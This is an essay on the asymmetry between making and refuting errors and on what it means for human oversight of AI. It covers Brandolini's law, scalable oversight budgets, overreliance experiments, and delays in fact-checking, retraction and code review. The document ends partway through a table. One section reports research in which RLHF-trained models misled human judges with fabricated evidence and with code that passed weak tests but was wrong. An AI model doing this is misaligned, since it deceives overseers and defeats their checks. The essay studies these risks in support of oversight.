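# Why errors cost more to refute than to make, and what this means for human oversight of AI

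## What it costs to make an error and to refute one

Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle, is the adage that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted it on Twitter in January 2013. According to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), he had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* before he watched a talk show where the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attacked each other. The remark became popular after a photograph of his slide from a May 2014 conference appeared on Twitter. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar complaint in 1845, writing that an opponent can state a half-truth in very few words, while showing that it is incomplete takes a long and dry essay.

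The adage now describes a practical problem in supervising artificial intelligence. A language model, a program that generates text, can write a plausible report or piece of software in seconds, but a person may need hours to decide whether to rely on it.

Brandolini did not measure the factor of ten. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law* calls the adage a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and prefers the weaker claim that nonsense often takes more energy to refute than to create. In a single case, the ratio can be far from ten. Jeff Yates, a disinformation journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a COVID-19 video that, by his account, took 15 minutes to make. Assuming eight-hour days, checking the video took almost a hundred times as long as making it.

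*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both costs for AI-written text. Seven language models wrote false or misleading news articles, and an AI agent with web search then checked the claims. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, or 12.4 times as much. That is close to Brandolini's figure, but the ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Nearly all of the spread comes from the price of writing, which differed about 33-fold between those two models, while the price of checking stayed between 15 and 22 cents. The price of checking covers only the agent's verdict and doesn't include the work of convincing a reader.

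The Gish gallop is a debating technique that exploits this problem. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the term in 1994 after the creationist Duane Gish, who made so many arguments, with so little regard for their accuracy, that opponents didn't have time to answer them. If a speaker makes twenty claims in ten minutes and each takes three minutes to answer, the opponent needs an hour. With only ten minutes, the opponent leaves seventeen claims unanswered. Opponents often respond by refuting the weakest claim, which may discredit the speaker but leaves the other nineteen unanswered. The reader of an AI-written report with two hundred factual claims is in much the same position as Gish's opponents, even if nobody intended it.

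### Checking a solution and finding one

Computer scientists often start from the opposite observation, that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A filled-in sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps half an hour to solve. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, whether or not there is a quick way to find the certificate. But this definition picks out problems that are easy to check, so it gives no reason to expect checking to be easy in general. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to tell that it has exactly two prime factors. If the sender includes the two primes, the check is quick.

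Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples in which checking an answer takes less work than producing it, about as much, or more. Checking a sudoku takes far less work than solving it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as finding it, because the checker has to do the addition again. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, a point on which Wei quotes Brandolini. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Wei adds that preparation can reduce the effort of checking. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases saves the checker from having to read through the code.

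Researchers disagree about which of these cases research itself resembles. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike claims that academic research, including research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, is easier to evaluate than to produce. Exceptions came up during the talk. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Leike answered that what matters is whether the exceptions extend to the work people care about.

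Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, discuss researchers who delegate most of the labour to AI agents. They argue that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. In their view, the effort of writing grows with length, while the effort of checking grows with both length and the depth of the reasoning, since a reviewer who skips a level can miss an error that compounds. They offer no measurements to support this, and the argument fits best when the reviewer has only the finished script. Test cases of the kind Wei describes remove part of the work of reconstructing the logic.

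Brandolini's law and the computer scientists' intuition can both be true because they compare checking with different things. The sudoku example compares it with finding a correct answer, while Brandolini's law compares it with producing something that only has to look right. Both hold whenever *w* < *v* < *r*, where *w* is the effort needed to produce a plausible wrong answer, *v* the effort needed to check an answer, and *r* the effort needed to produce a right one.

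AI can make *w* very low, because the producer of an error doesn't have to aim at truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech made without regard for truth, and *The Polite Liar* (2025) reviews several papers that apply the idea to AI-generated text. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks for four forms of it in the output of language models: empty rhetoric, weasel words, confident claims without evidence, and paltering (true statements that mislead by what they omit). A checker can look up a claim that lacks evidence, but checking sentence by sentence won't catch paltering, because each sentence is true.

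The amount of checking needed also depends on whether the work is sound. One valid counterexample is enough to reject a piece of work, but accepting it requires checking that every step is sound. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and one is false. A reader who checks them in random order will find the false one after about 50 checks on average and can stop there. If all 100 are true, the reader has to check every one to know that. If somebody points out the false claim, the reader only has to check that one. Several oversight methods depend on this reduction in work. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, the person or weaker AI model that decides whether to accept an answer.

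### Generation, verification and refutation

Generation cost is the time, money or computation needed to produce a piece of work, whether right or wrong. Verification cost is what it takes to decide whether the work is correct. Refutation cost is what it takes to find a particular error, show that it is an error, and get people to stop relying on it. Even correct work has a verification cost. Refuting flawed work can go on long after a reviewer has reached a verdict, because the people who believed the error are often not the people who found it.

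Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* that the effort of producing scientific papers used to help filter them. A plausible paper took expertise and a lot of labour, and AI has removed much of the need for both without reducing the work of verification to match. A verifier has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions the author may not have stated, and check that the evidence supports the claims. The author works out this structure once, but every reader who wants to verify the paper has to rebuild it from the prose.

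Ma doubts that better AI alone will restore the balance, because paper mills, which sell fabricated papers, and careless authors can keep using unreliable models even when better ones exist. This is a good reason not to count on better generators, but a weaker reason to doubt better checkers, since a journal could run an accurate checker on every submission. Ma replies that each paper needs its own check, but that is a serious obstacle only while each check takes a lot of work.

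To refute an error, someone has to find it, establish that it is an error, persuade the people who accepted it, and repeat the correction when the belief returns. Suppose an AI model writes a forty-page report on drinking water for a city council, and one of its 120 references, cited for a figure on lead exposure, is to a journal article that does not exist. Generating that reference took almost no work. Language models do invent references, and Feng and Liu warn that a fabricated one can survive peer review and enter the literature.

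The faulty reference is slow to find because it looks like the others, with a sensible title and a volume number. A council employee would need six hours to look up all 120 references at three minutes each, and looking up a random twelve would give a one-in-ten chance of finding the faulty one.

Then the employee has to confirm the error. A search can miss an article that exists, because the title may be slightly wrong or the database incomplete. So the employee checks the journal's table of contents for that volume, goes through the supposed author's publications, and perhaps writes to the author. Even if the article does not exist, the lead figure may be true, so somebody has to look for other evidence before the council knows whether to change the number or only the footnote.

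By this time the councillors have read the report, one has used the figure in a speech, and the draft budget has a line for replacing pipes. All of these people have to receive the correction, believe it, and revise whatever they based on the figure.

Over time, people can partly revert to a false belief that has been corrected, and the first version of the report stays in circulation. Six months later, a local newspaper might quote the old figure, or another AI system might retrieve it as a source, and somebody would have to explain the error again.

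A measure that reduces one part of the work of refuting an error may not reduce the others. Software that matches references against a database makes invented articles easy to find, but it doesn't help correct a councillor who remembers the figure. Checking the report before it goes out avoids the work of persuasion and repetition, because nobody has believed the error yet.

### Scalable oversight and the price of human time

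Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for them to check directly. A much-cited definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) stresses difficulty, since the systems may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also includes time, describing the problem as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training despite human judges' limited skills and time.

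The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, considers time the more central limit. People could eventually understand most actions of an AI system if they investigated for long enough, but they don't have time to do this for every action. A project therefore has to decide how much oversight each action gets, which determines how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. For example, ten reviewers who each work thirty hours a week have 18,000 minutes in total. If AI agents submit 1,000 changes a week, the reviewers have 18 minutes for each change, and if the agents submit 10,000, they have less than two.

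There are signs of this squeeze in software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They examined code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI use, but their comments per thousand lines on those changes fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate. For changes with traceable AI use, the rate fell to 36% of that level. Comments are only a rough proxy for attention, and reviewers may have less to say about cleaner code or may leave routine remarks to automated tools. Still, this is the pattern one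 would expect if reviewers had to spread a roughly fixed amount of attention over more lines.

Human reviewers' time is the scarce input because spending on computers can increase the supply of everything else. More computation produces more generated work and more automated checking, but it does not lengthen a reviewer's day, and training another expert takes years. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects human oversight to remain too expensive to apply to every action in training, and even more so in deployment. It describes the increasingly common practice of delegating the judging to a cheaper AI model, which can cover vastly more cases but is less accurate than human oversight and typically weaker than the system it oversees.

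### A training signal or a gate

How much a missed error matters depends on how the verdict is used. It can serve as a training signal, which helps to adjust a model's future behaviour, or as a gate, which determines whether a particular piece of work goes into use.

Rating a sample of answers may be enough for training. If judges rate one answer in fifty, what the model learns from those ratings can carry over to the unrated answers, and the judges' random mistakes partly cancel out. Consistent mistakes don't cancel out, so judges who regularly accept well-formatted invented references will train a model to produce them.

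In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano states a condition under which good average behaviour is enough. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, because developers can retrain the system before its mistakes add up to something irreversible. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that a single decision can make, *k* the number of decisions made before the system has learned from new data, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to come within a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T* of the total value that an aligned system would achieve. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks as the system stays in use. But if ρ*k* is large, the bound is useless, because the system could do unacceptable damage before anyone retrains it. Training theory supports such a bound for simple (convex) problems, but Christiano argues only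 informally that neural networks should behave similarly.

Buhl and colleagues design a setting to fit this condition. They imagine an AI research agent that works in an offline data centre, which is reset after each fixed period of work. Their argument for the agent's safety allows errors in a small fraction of cases.

When a single error can do serious harm, it is not enough for a gate, where work needs permission to continue, to catch most errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, says that limited, expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may not prevent significant harm from rare failures. An error that gets through because nobody checked it, or because the check missed it, is an escaped error, and its refutation cost falls on whoever uses the work. Oversight can also be too slow, which Shlegeris distinguishes from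 yielding too few verdicts for its budget. Late verdicts can slow training, and at a gate they leave AI agents waiting, which gives their operators a reason to shorten the review.

The developer of the model that wrote the council's report might be able to make invented articles rarer in the next version by checking the references in just one report out of twenty. But the council has only its own report, and checking other reports won't remove the invented article from it.

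## Finding an error in work someone else produced

Before anyone can refute an error, somebody has to notice it, usually in work that another person or an AI system wrote. The checker has to work out the intended argument, choose what to inspect, test it, and decide when to stop.

Suppose the council's report on drinking water also contains a statistical analysis. In a district where the water company replaced its lead pipes, the average level of lead in children's blood fell from 3.0 to 2.1 micrograms per decilitre, and the report concludes that the new pipes cut the level by 30%. Every number is accurate, but over the same years the average also fell from 3.0 to 2.2 in districts that kept their old pipes, so the new pipes probably account for only about 0.1 micrograms of the 0.9-microgram drop.

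### What a checker does

To recover the argument, the checker has to see that the 30% comes from comparing one district before and after, and that this comparison assumes nothing else changed, which the report doesn't mention. A person who had done the analysis would at least remember choosing the comparison. In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article on the Kansas Press Association's website, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies which found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. Someone who asks an AI model for an analysis is in the position of a reader, even if their name goes on it.

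An argument is harder to reconstruct when its sources are unclear. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) studied academic researchers who use language models. They found that the models often make answers hard to verify, because it is unclear which sources an answer draws on and because the answer may not match its source.

The checker then has to choose what to inspect. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials at a university, cites research showing that most people judge online information by rules of thumb because systematic checking takes too much effort. Some of those rules work badly on AI output. People tend to find a text more credible when it is easy to read, but a language model writes its good and bad work in the same confident prose. Feigh points out that this gives the checker few clues about where to look.

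Testing the chosen part can be quick or very slow. Recomputing the 30% takes a few seconds with a calculator. To find the problem with the comparison, the checker has to think to ask about other districts and then get their data.

Someone who writes an analysis can usually tell when it is finished, or at least good enough. Knowing when to stop checking one is harder because, Feigh writes, the checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take. If the error could be anywhere, the checker can't safely skip any part. If it could take any form, no list of tests is complete. Recomputing every figure in the lead analysis, for example, would never reveal the wrong comparison. And because there may be no error at all, finding nothing could mean either that the work is sound or that the checker missed something.

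Suppose the checker thinks there is a 20% chance that the report contains a serious error, and that one careful reading would catch such an error 60% of the time. If the checker finds nothing on the first reading, the chance that an error remains falls to (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9%. After a second reading with no errors found, it falls to about 4%.

Another reading is worthwhile if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the current chance of an error, *d* the chance that the reading catches it, *L* the loss if the error goes uncaught, and *c* the cost of the reading. If *L* is £10,000 and each reading takes £300 of staff time, the first reading is worth £1,200 and the second about £550. A third would be worth about £230, so the checker should stop after two. In practice the checker has to guess *p* and *d*. The second reading is worth less than £550 if the same person does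 it, because someone who overlooked a wrong comparison once will probably overlook it again.

People also miss rare things more often than common ones. Airport security inspectors, for example, are more likely to miss unusual threats, which Feigh attributes to how easily they conclude that a rare threat isn't there. If the same is true of written work, then as AI models improve, the number of errors reviewers miss will fall by a smaller percentage than the number the models make. Suppose a model's serious errors fall from ten per hundred reports to one, a drop of 90%, while the share that reviewers miss rises from 10% to 40%. The number of missed errors then falls from 1 per hundred reports to 0.4, a drop of 60%.

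Those miss rates are made up, and scanning a suitcase differs from following an argument. But Feigh also describes how people who supervise automated systems become less vigilant when the systems usually perform well. Checking feels unproductive when it usually finds nothing wrong.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

How much work it takes to test a claim depends on what kind of check is available. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. A bounded check confirms an answer with little work and without reconstructing how anyone reached it. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix *A* is a nonzero vector *v* that the matrix only scales, so that *Av* = λ*v* for some number λ. Finding the eigenvectors of a large matrix by hand is laborious, but a student who could not find one can still check a proposed one with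 a single multiplication. If *A* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and someone proposes *v* = (1, 1), then *Av* = (3, 3), which is 3*v*, so *v* is an eigenvector.

In an unbounded check, the checker has no equation to put the answer into. One of Osano's examples is deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model for a growth process. The two curves can look almost identical early on, so the checker has to know whether something, such as food or space, will eventually limit the growth. Deciding whether a before-and-after comparison is the right method for the lead data is also an unbounded check.

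Osano argues that answering such questions takes about as much skill as doing the work oneself, and often more, since it is easier to avoid a plausible error than to spot one. The paper cites research in which undergraduates were often poor at deciding whether a proof was valid, and sometimes relied on its format or apparent authority. This research suggests that checking a proof takes skill, but it doesn't show that checking takes more skill than writing, since the same students might have done even worse at writing the proofs.

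Only bounded checks, then, reliably take less effort than doing the work. An unbounded check is sometimes quick too, as when a statistician who has seen a hundred before-and-after comparisons asks about the other districts within a minute, but that speed comes from years of training. Osano worries that people who delegate work to AI won't acquire that training. In a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students, unrestricted access to a GPT-4 mathematics tutor raised their practice scores but lowered their scores in a later exam without the tutor. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not lower exam scores. The exam tested students on solving problems, not checking solutions, so the result is relevant to Osano's worry only if the two skills go together.

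A bounded check establishes only what it tests. Multiplying a matrix by a proposed eigenvector shows whether the answer is right, whereas confirming that a probability lies between 0 and 1 rules out few errors. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, describe a 2025 study by Rein of programming tasks with unit tests, which run code and compare its output with the expected result. In that study, AI-written code that passed the tests was often still unfit for use.

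*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort as depending on how much of the work software can check. Let *E* be the size of a task, *n* the share of it that is new, and *h* the effort of reviewing one unit of work by hand. Routine work with good automatic checks, such as a simple bug fix, takes roughly the same human effort at any size. A standard report takes effort proportional to *hE*, because a person has to review it. Frontier research takes (*n* + *h*)*E*, because a person also has to specify what the result should be. In this model, a faster AI system doesn't reduce review effort, and doubling the length of a report doubles that effort. The model assumes that reviewers keep up their standards, but they could instead skim a longer report.

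### Why people accept answers they could have checked

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. This can easily happen at work. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI in their jobs have relied on its output without evaluating it. One common explanation for overreliance is that people are biased towards the answer in front of them, or trust AI too much.

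*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead weigh costs and benefits, not necessarily consciously. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or just accept it. They accept it when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. This is roughly the rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* from above, with each person's impressions in place of the true values.

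The proposal would explain why, in earlier experiments, AI systems' explanations of their answers mostly left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Many researchers had expected explanations to help people catch more errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, reading an AI model's argument about a passage can be as much work as reading the passage. On their account, an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier.

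In five studies, 731 people had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. In some conditions the AI also highlighted the path to its suggested exit, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, but it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the large ones, which take the most effort to solve unaided. When the AI wrote out its path as directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the path turned blue once it crossed a wall, and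 no one accepted a wrong suggestion.

People also relied less on wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could trade part of a 100-credit reward for an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighting to reduce overreliance in the medium mazes too, but did not find this. They also expected explanations to make less difference to people who enjoy effortful thinking, since those people would have checked anyway, but did not find this in the large mazes. The maze was a favourable case, because following a line to see whether it crosses a wall is a bounded check and the simulated AI's mistakes were always visible. Real explanations can be incomplete or wrong. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed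 the puzzles.

Explanations seem to help less when checking them takes expertise. Feigh cites a study in which AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, which looks like the reverse of the maze result. Both results make sense if an explanation's usefulness depends on how much effort it takes to check. A highlighted path is easy to follow even in a large maze, but an argument about a hard question is usually hard to check.

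Another remedy is to make it less convenient to accept the AI's answer, for example by making people wait before they see its explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Noticing an error may not be enough either, since people are less likely to fix a mistake they have identified when the fix takes more work, according to research that Feigh cites.

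### Training that rewards errors people miss

Human judgements also shape future output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. People give low ratings to answers with errors they notice, but an answer with an error they miss can be rated as highly as a correct one.

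Suppose a model makes 10 errors in every 100 answers. Five are obvious, and judges catch 90% of those. The other five are subtle, and judges catch 20%. In total, the judges catch 5.5 errors and miss 4.5. If training removes the obvious errors, five remain, of which the judges catch one and miss four. The model is now wrong half as often, but the share of errors that judges catch has dropped from 55% to 20%. If training instead turns the obvious errors into subtle ones, the judges miss eight of the ten. Either outcome can occur without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training doesn't penalize errors that take the judges too much effort to detect.

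Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges, 35 experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and the judges, 10 students with programming experience, had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could write and run their own tests.

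The models trained on stand-ins for human approval, not on these judges' verdicts. For reading, one stand-in imitated earlier evaluations of answers and arguments, and another imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests available. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple.

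Training barely changed how often the models were right. Judges nevertheless approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, and made more mistakes:

| Task and training reward | Judges' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
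| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, judges ended up doing worse than a coin toss, though they put in as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540). The trained models' wrong answers were harder to check because they came with more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that a judge wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while a program from before training passed 58.3%.

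Researchers often cited this as evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious faults. During training, the software cut each passage to about a tenth of its typical length, so the model usually could not have known the right answer. The models that assigned the reward never saw the passage, so they could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

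Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward, using full passages and a newer model that reasoned step by step. This time accuracy rose with the reward. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower, though training no longer reduced it as it had in the original set-up. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. Wen and colleagues replied that shortening passages this way is common in training software, and that hiding the passage imitates judges who have no time to read long articles.

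The table therefore shows what can happen when the reward barely depends on whether an answer is right, but it is poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that the underlying incentive exists. A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this, because models trained on true correctness misled judges far less often when their answers were wrong. So giving a judge more time, or a better way to check, may improve what the model learns as well as the verdict on a single answer.

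### The verification burden

Researchers and journalists now often call the work of checking AI output the verification burden. Feigh, who links the term to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems, describes the burden as the mental effort of regaining authority over work that a person has partly delegated but is still responsible for. The engineer David Woods described this problem in 1985, when automation was much simpler. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) defines the burden more broadly, as the workload, time, mental effort and coordination needed to manage verification. It argues that the time workers save on typing can go into checking instead.

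Press coverage has exaggerated the evidence. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, cites Feigh's article under a headline claiming that errors erase any productivity gains from AI. But Feigh writes that the studies do not establish a universal verification "tax", and cites both gains in office work and a trial in which experienced software developers became slower.

In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), engineers felt they had to verify and justify AI output before they could stand behind it. One said that AI had not eased the mental load, because "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it". This fits poorly with the view in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* that the burden of verification is lighter in software because automated tests do the checking. An engineer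 who is accountable for the code also has to answer questions that the tests don't cover. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), on small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes similar decisions outside software about whether an output is good enough to reuse, when to escalate it to someone else, and when to go back to other sources.

The person who saves time is not always the one who does the checking. *AI Debt*, a paper on the hidden costs of generative AI, argues that organisations should therefore measure time savings across a whole workflow. Under the rule above, an employee who forwards an unchecked report saves *c* and leaves most of *L* to somebody else, so skipping the check can make sense for the employee even when it is bad for the organisation. Lockey and Gillespie give the example of Deloitte Australia, which apologised in October 2025 after a A$440,000 report for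 the federal government turned out to contain multiple AI-generated errors.

The burden is also heavier for less skilled people. *Verified, not generated* calls it regressive because, when AI study materials vary in quality, strong students should be able to pick out what is useful, while weaker ones either act on the errors or discard the material. Organisations could face a similar problem. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that if overloaded expert reviewers resign, their replacements may be junior colleagues who trust AI output more and sign it off quickly.

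## Measured costs of checking in journalism, science and software

Brandolini's law is about the ratio between the effort needed to refute an error and the effort needed to make it, so testing the law requires measuring both. Few field studies record both. Studies in each field mostly record delays: in journalism and social media, how long a correction takes to appear; in science, how long a flawed paper stands before a journal retracts it; and in software, how long code waits for a reviewer.

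A long wait or a growing queue doesn't show that checking takes more work than writing. Suppose fifty volunteers each send a software project one change a week, and each change takes two hours to write and one hour to review. If the only reviewer has thirty hours a week, the backlog grows by twenty changes a week.

### Fact-checks and crowd-written notes

*The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking* (Hassan, Adair and colleagues, 2015) reports that professional fact-checkers take about a day to research and write a typical article about a factual claim. That time includes explaining the evidence to readers, so it covers more of the work of refutation than the time needed to reach a verdict alone. It excludes the work of reaching the people who believed the claim.

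Automated checking is far cheaper than human checking. An AI agent's check in *VEX-Bench* cost about 18 cents. If a fact-checker's day costs an employer $320, that is about 1,800 times as much. But the agent only delivers a verdict, while a fact-checker may telephone people and has to write something that readers will accept. Still, Brandolini's ratio depends heavily on who does the checking. Checking a *VEX-Bench* article costs about 12 times as much as writing it if an agent does the work, and about 22,000 times as much if a person spends a day on it.

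On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short, sourced corrections called Community Notes. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a note appears under a post only if enough raters with different political perspectives find it helpful. Because the work is unpaid, researchers have mainly measured the delay before a note appears.

In *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) found that notes took an average of 14 days to go from submission to publication in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022.

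The two figures are measured from different starting points, but the main reason for the gap is probably that one is a median and the other an average. For example, if nine notes take 15 hours and a tenth takes 134 days, the median is 15 hours and the average is 14 days. The median is the better guide to a typical published note, but the average also reflects the notes that wait for months.

Even 15 hours is late, because most views and shares come in the first hours after a post. Attaching a note roughly halves later reshares, but notes reduce the total spread of false or misleading posts by only about 16 to 21%. Together, these figures imply that only 32 to 42% of the reshares were still to come when the note appeared, so roughly three fifths of the spread had already happened.

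Delays are worse in an emergency. When ISD sampled widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% had a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

Fortune (2025), reporting on the DDIA study, said that more than 90% of Community Notes never get published on X. By early 2025, 77,108 notes in English, or 17% of the total, had received no ratings. DDIA also found that volunteers were submitting notes faster than others were rating them.

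In Community Notes, the scarce input is agreement among raters. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a rumour that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in a ballot count. The rumour was easy to disprove, and volunteers wrote fifty notes about it, but none appeared because the raters could not agree.

In late 2025 X began letting AI accounts write notes, and 27 had enrolled by the time of R Street's study. Human raters assess these notes in the same way as other notes. An AI account can reduce the work of writing a correction, but every note it submits adds to the raters' work.

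Crowd-written notes also rely on paid work done elsewhere. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, reports that professional fact-checks are the third most common kind of reference in proposed notes, and that X publishes notes citing them faster than other notes. Full Fact has an interest in these findings because it opposes ending Meta's programme of paid fact-checking. X may also publish these notes faster because professionals choose to check claims with clear evidence, on which raters would agree sooner anyway.

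### Retraction and replication

In science, the usual measure is the time from publication to retraction, a journal's notice withdrawing an article. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) examined 2,047 retracted biomedical articles in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* The average time to retraction was 33 months. It was 50 months for articles published in or before 2002 and 24 months for later ones.

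Part of that improvement comes from the sample itself. It includes an article published in 2010 only if the journal retracted it within about two years, so it misses slow retractions of recent articles. It also leaves out flawed articles that journals never retract.

The 33-month delay also does not measure labour. For much of that time nobody may have noticed anything wrong, and the case may then be held up by a university committee or the authors' lawyers. The delay still matters because other researchers can cite the article and build on it in the meantime.

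*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) describes an attempt to replicate 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, repeating each one to see whether the result held. The project took eight years and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

None of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail to repeat without asking the original authors, and for about a third of the experiments they did not reply or were no help. The data needed to plan the statistics were public for only four experiments. Much of the effort therefore went into working out what the original researchers had done. A reader of an AI-written analysis faces the same work on a smaller scale.

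A replication probably takes at least as much labour as the original experiment, because the replicator has to reconstruct the method before repeating the laboratory work. The project did not record what the original experiments cost, so it doesn't provide a ratio of replication cost to original cost. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second team may have made the mistake.

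Reading a paper is much faster than repeating the work it reports, especially for a machine. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 23,000 submissions, and AI systems reviewed them within a day (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, 2026). But an AI reviewer that reads only the submission cannot discover that an experiment would fail in another laboratory.

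### Code review in firms that use AI agents

The data are better for software, because platforms such as GitHub record each step of the work. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, reviewers comment on it and may ask for revisions, and someone merges it into the main body of code.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used such records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the activity of engineering teams, to measure how coding and reviewing changed after firms adopted AI coding agents. These agents can carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. The study compared these firms with others that adopted the agents later or not at all.

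The August 2026 version of their working paper covers 718 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November update with 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and data up to August 2026. The changes after adoption were larger in the update:

| Change after adopting AI agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
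| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Time from submission | +49% (to merging) | +56.1% (to approval) |
| Finished work (resolved issues) | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

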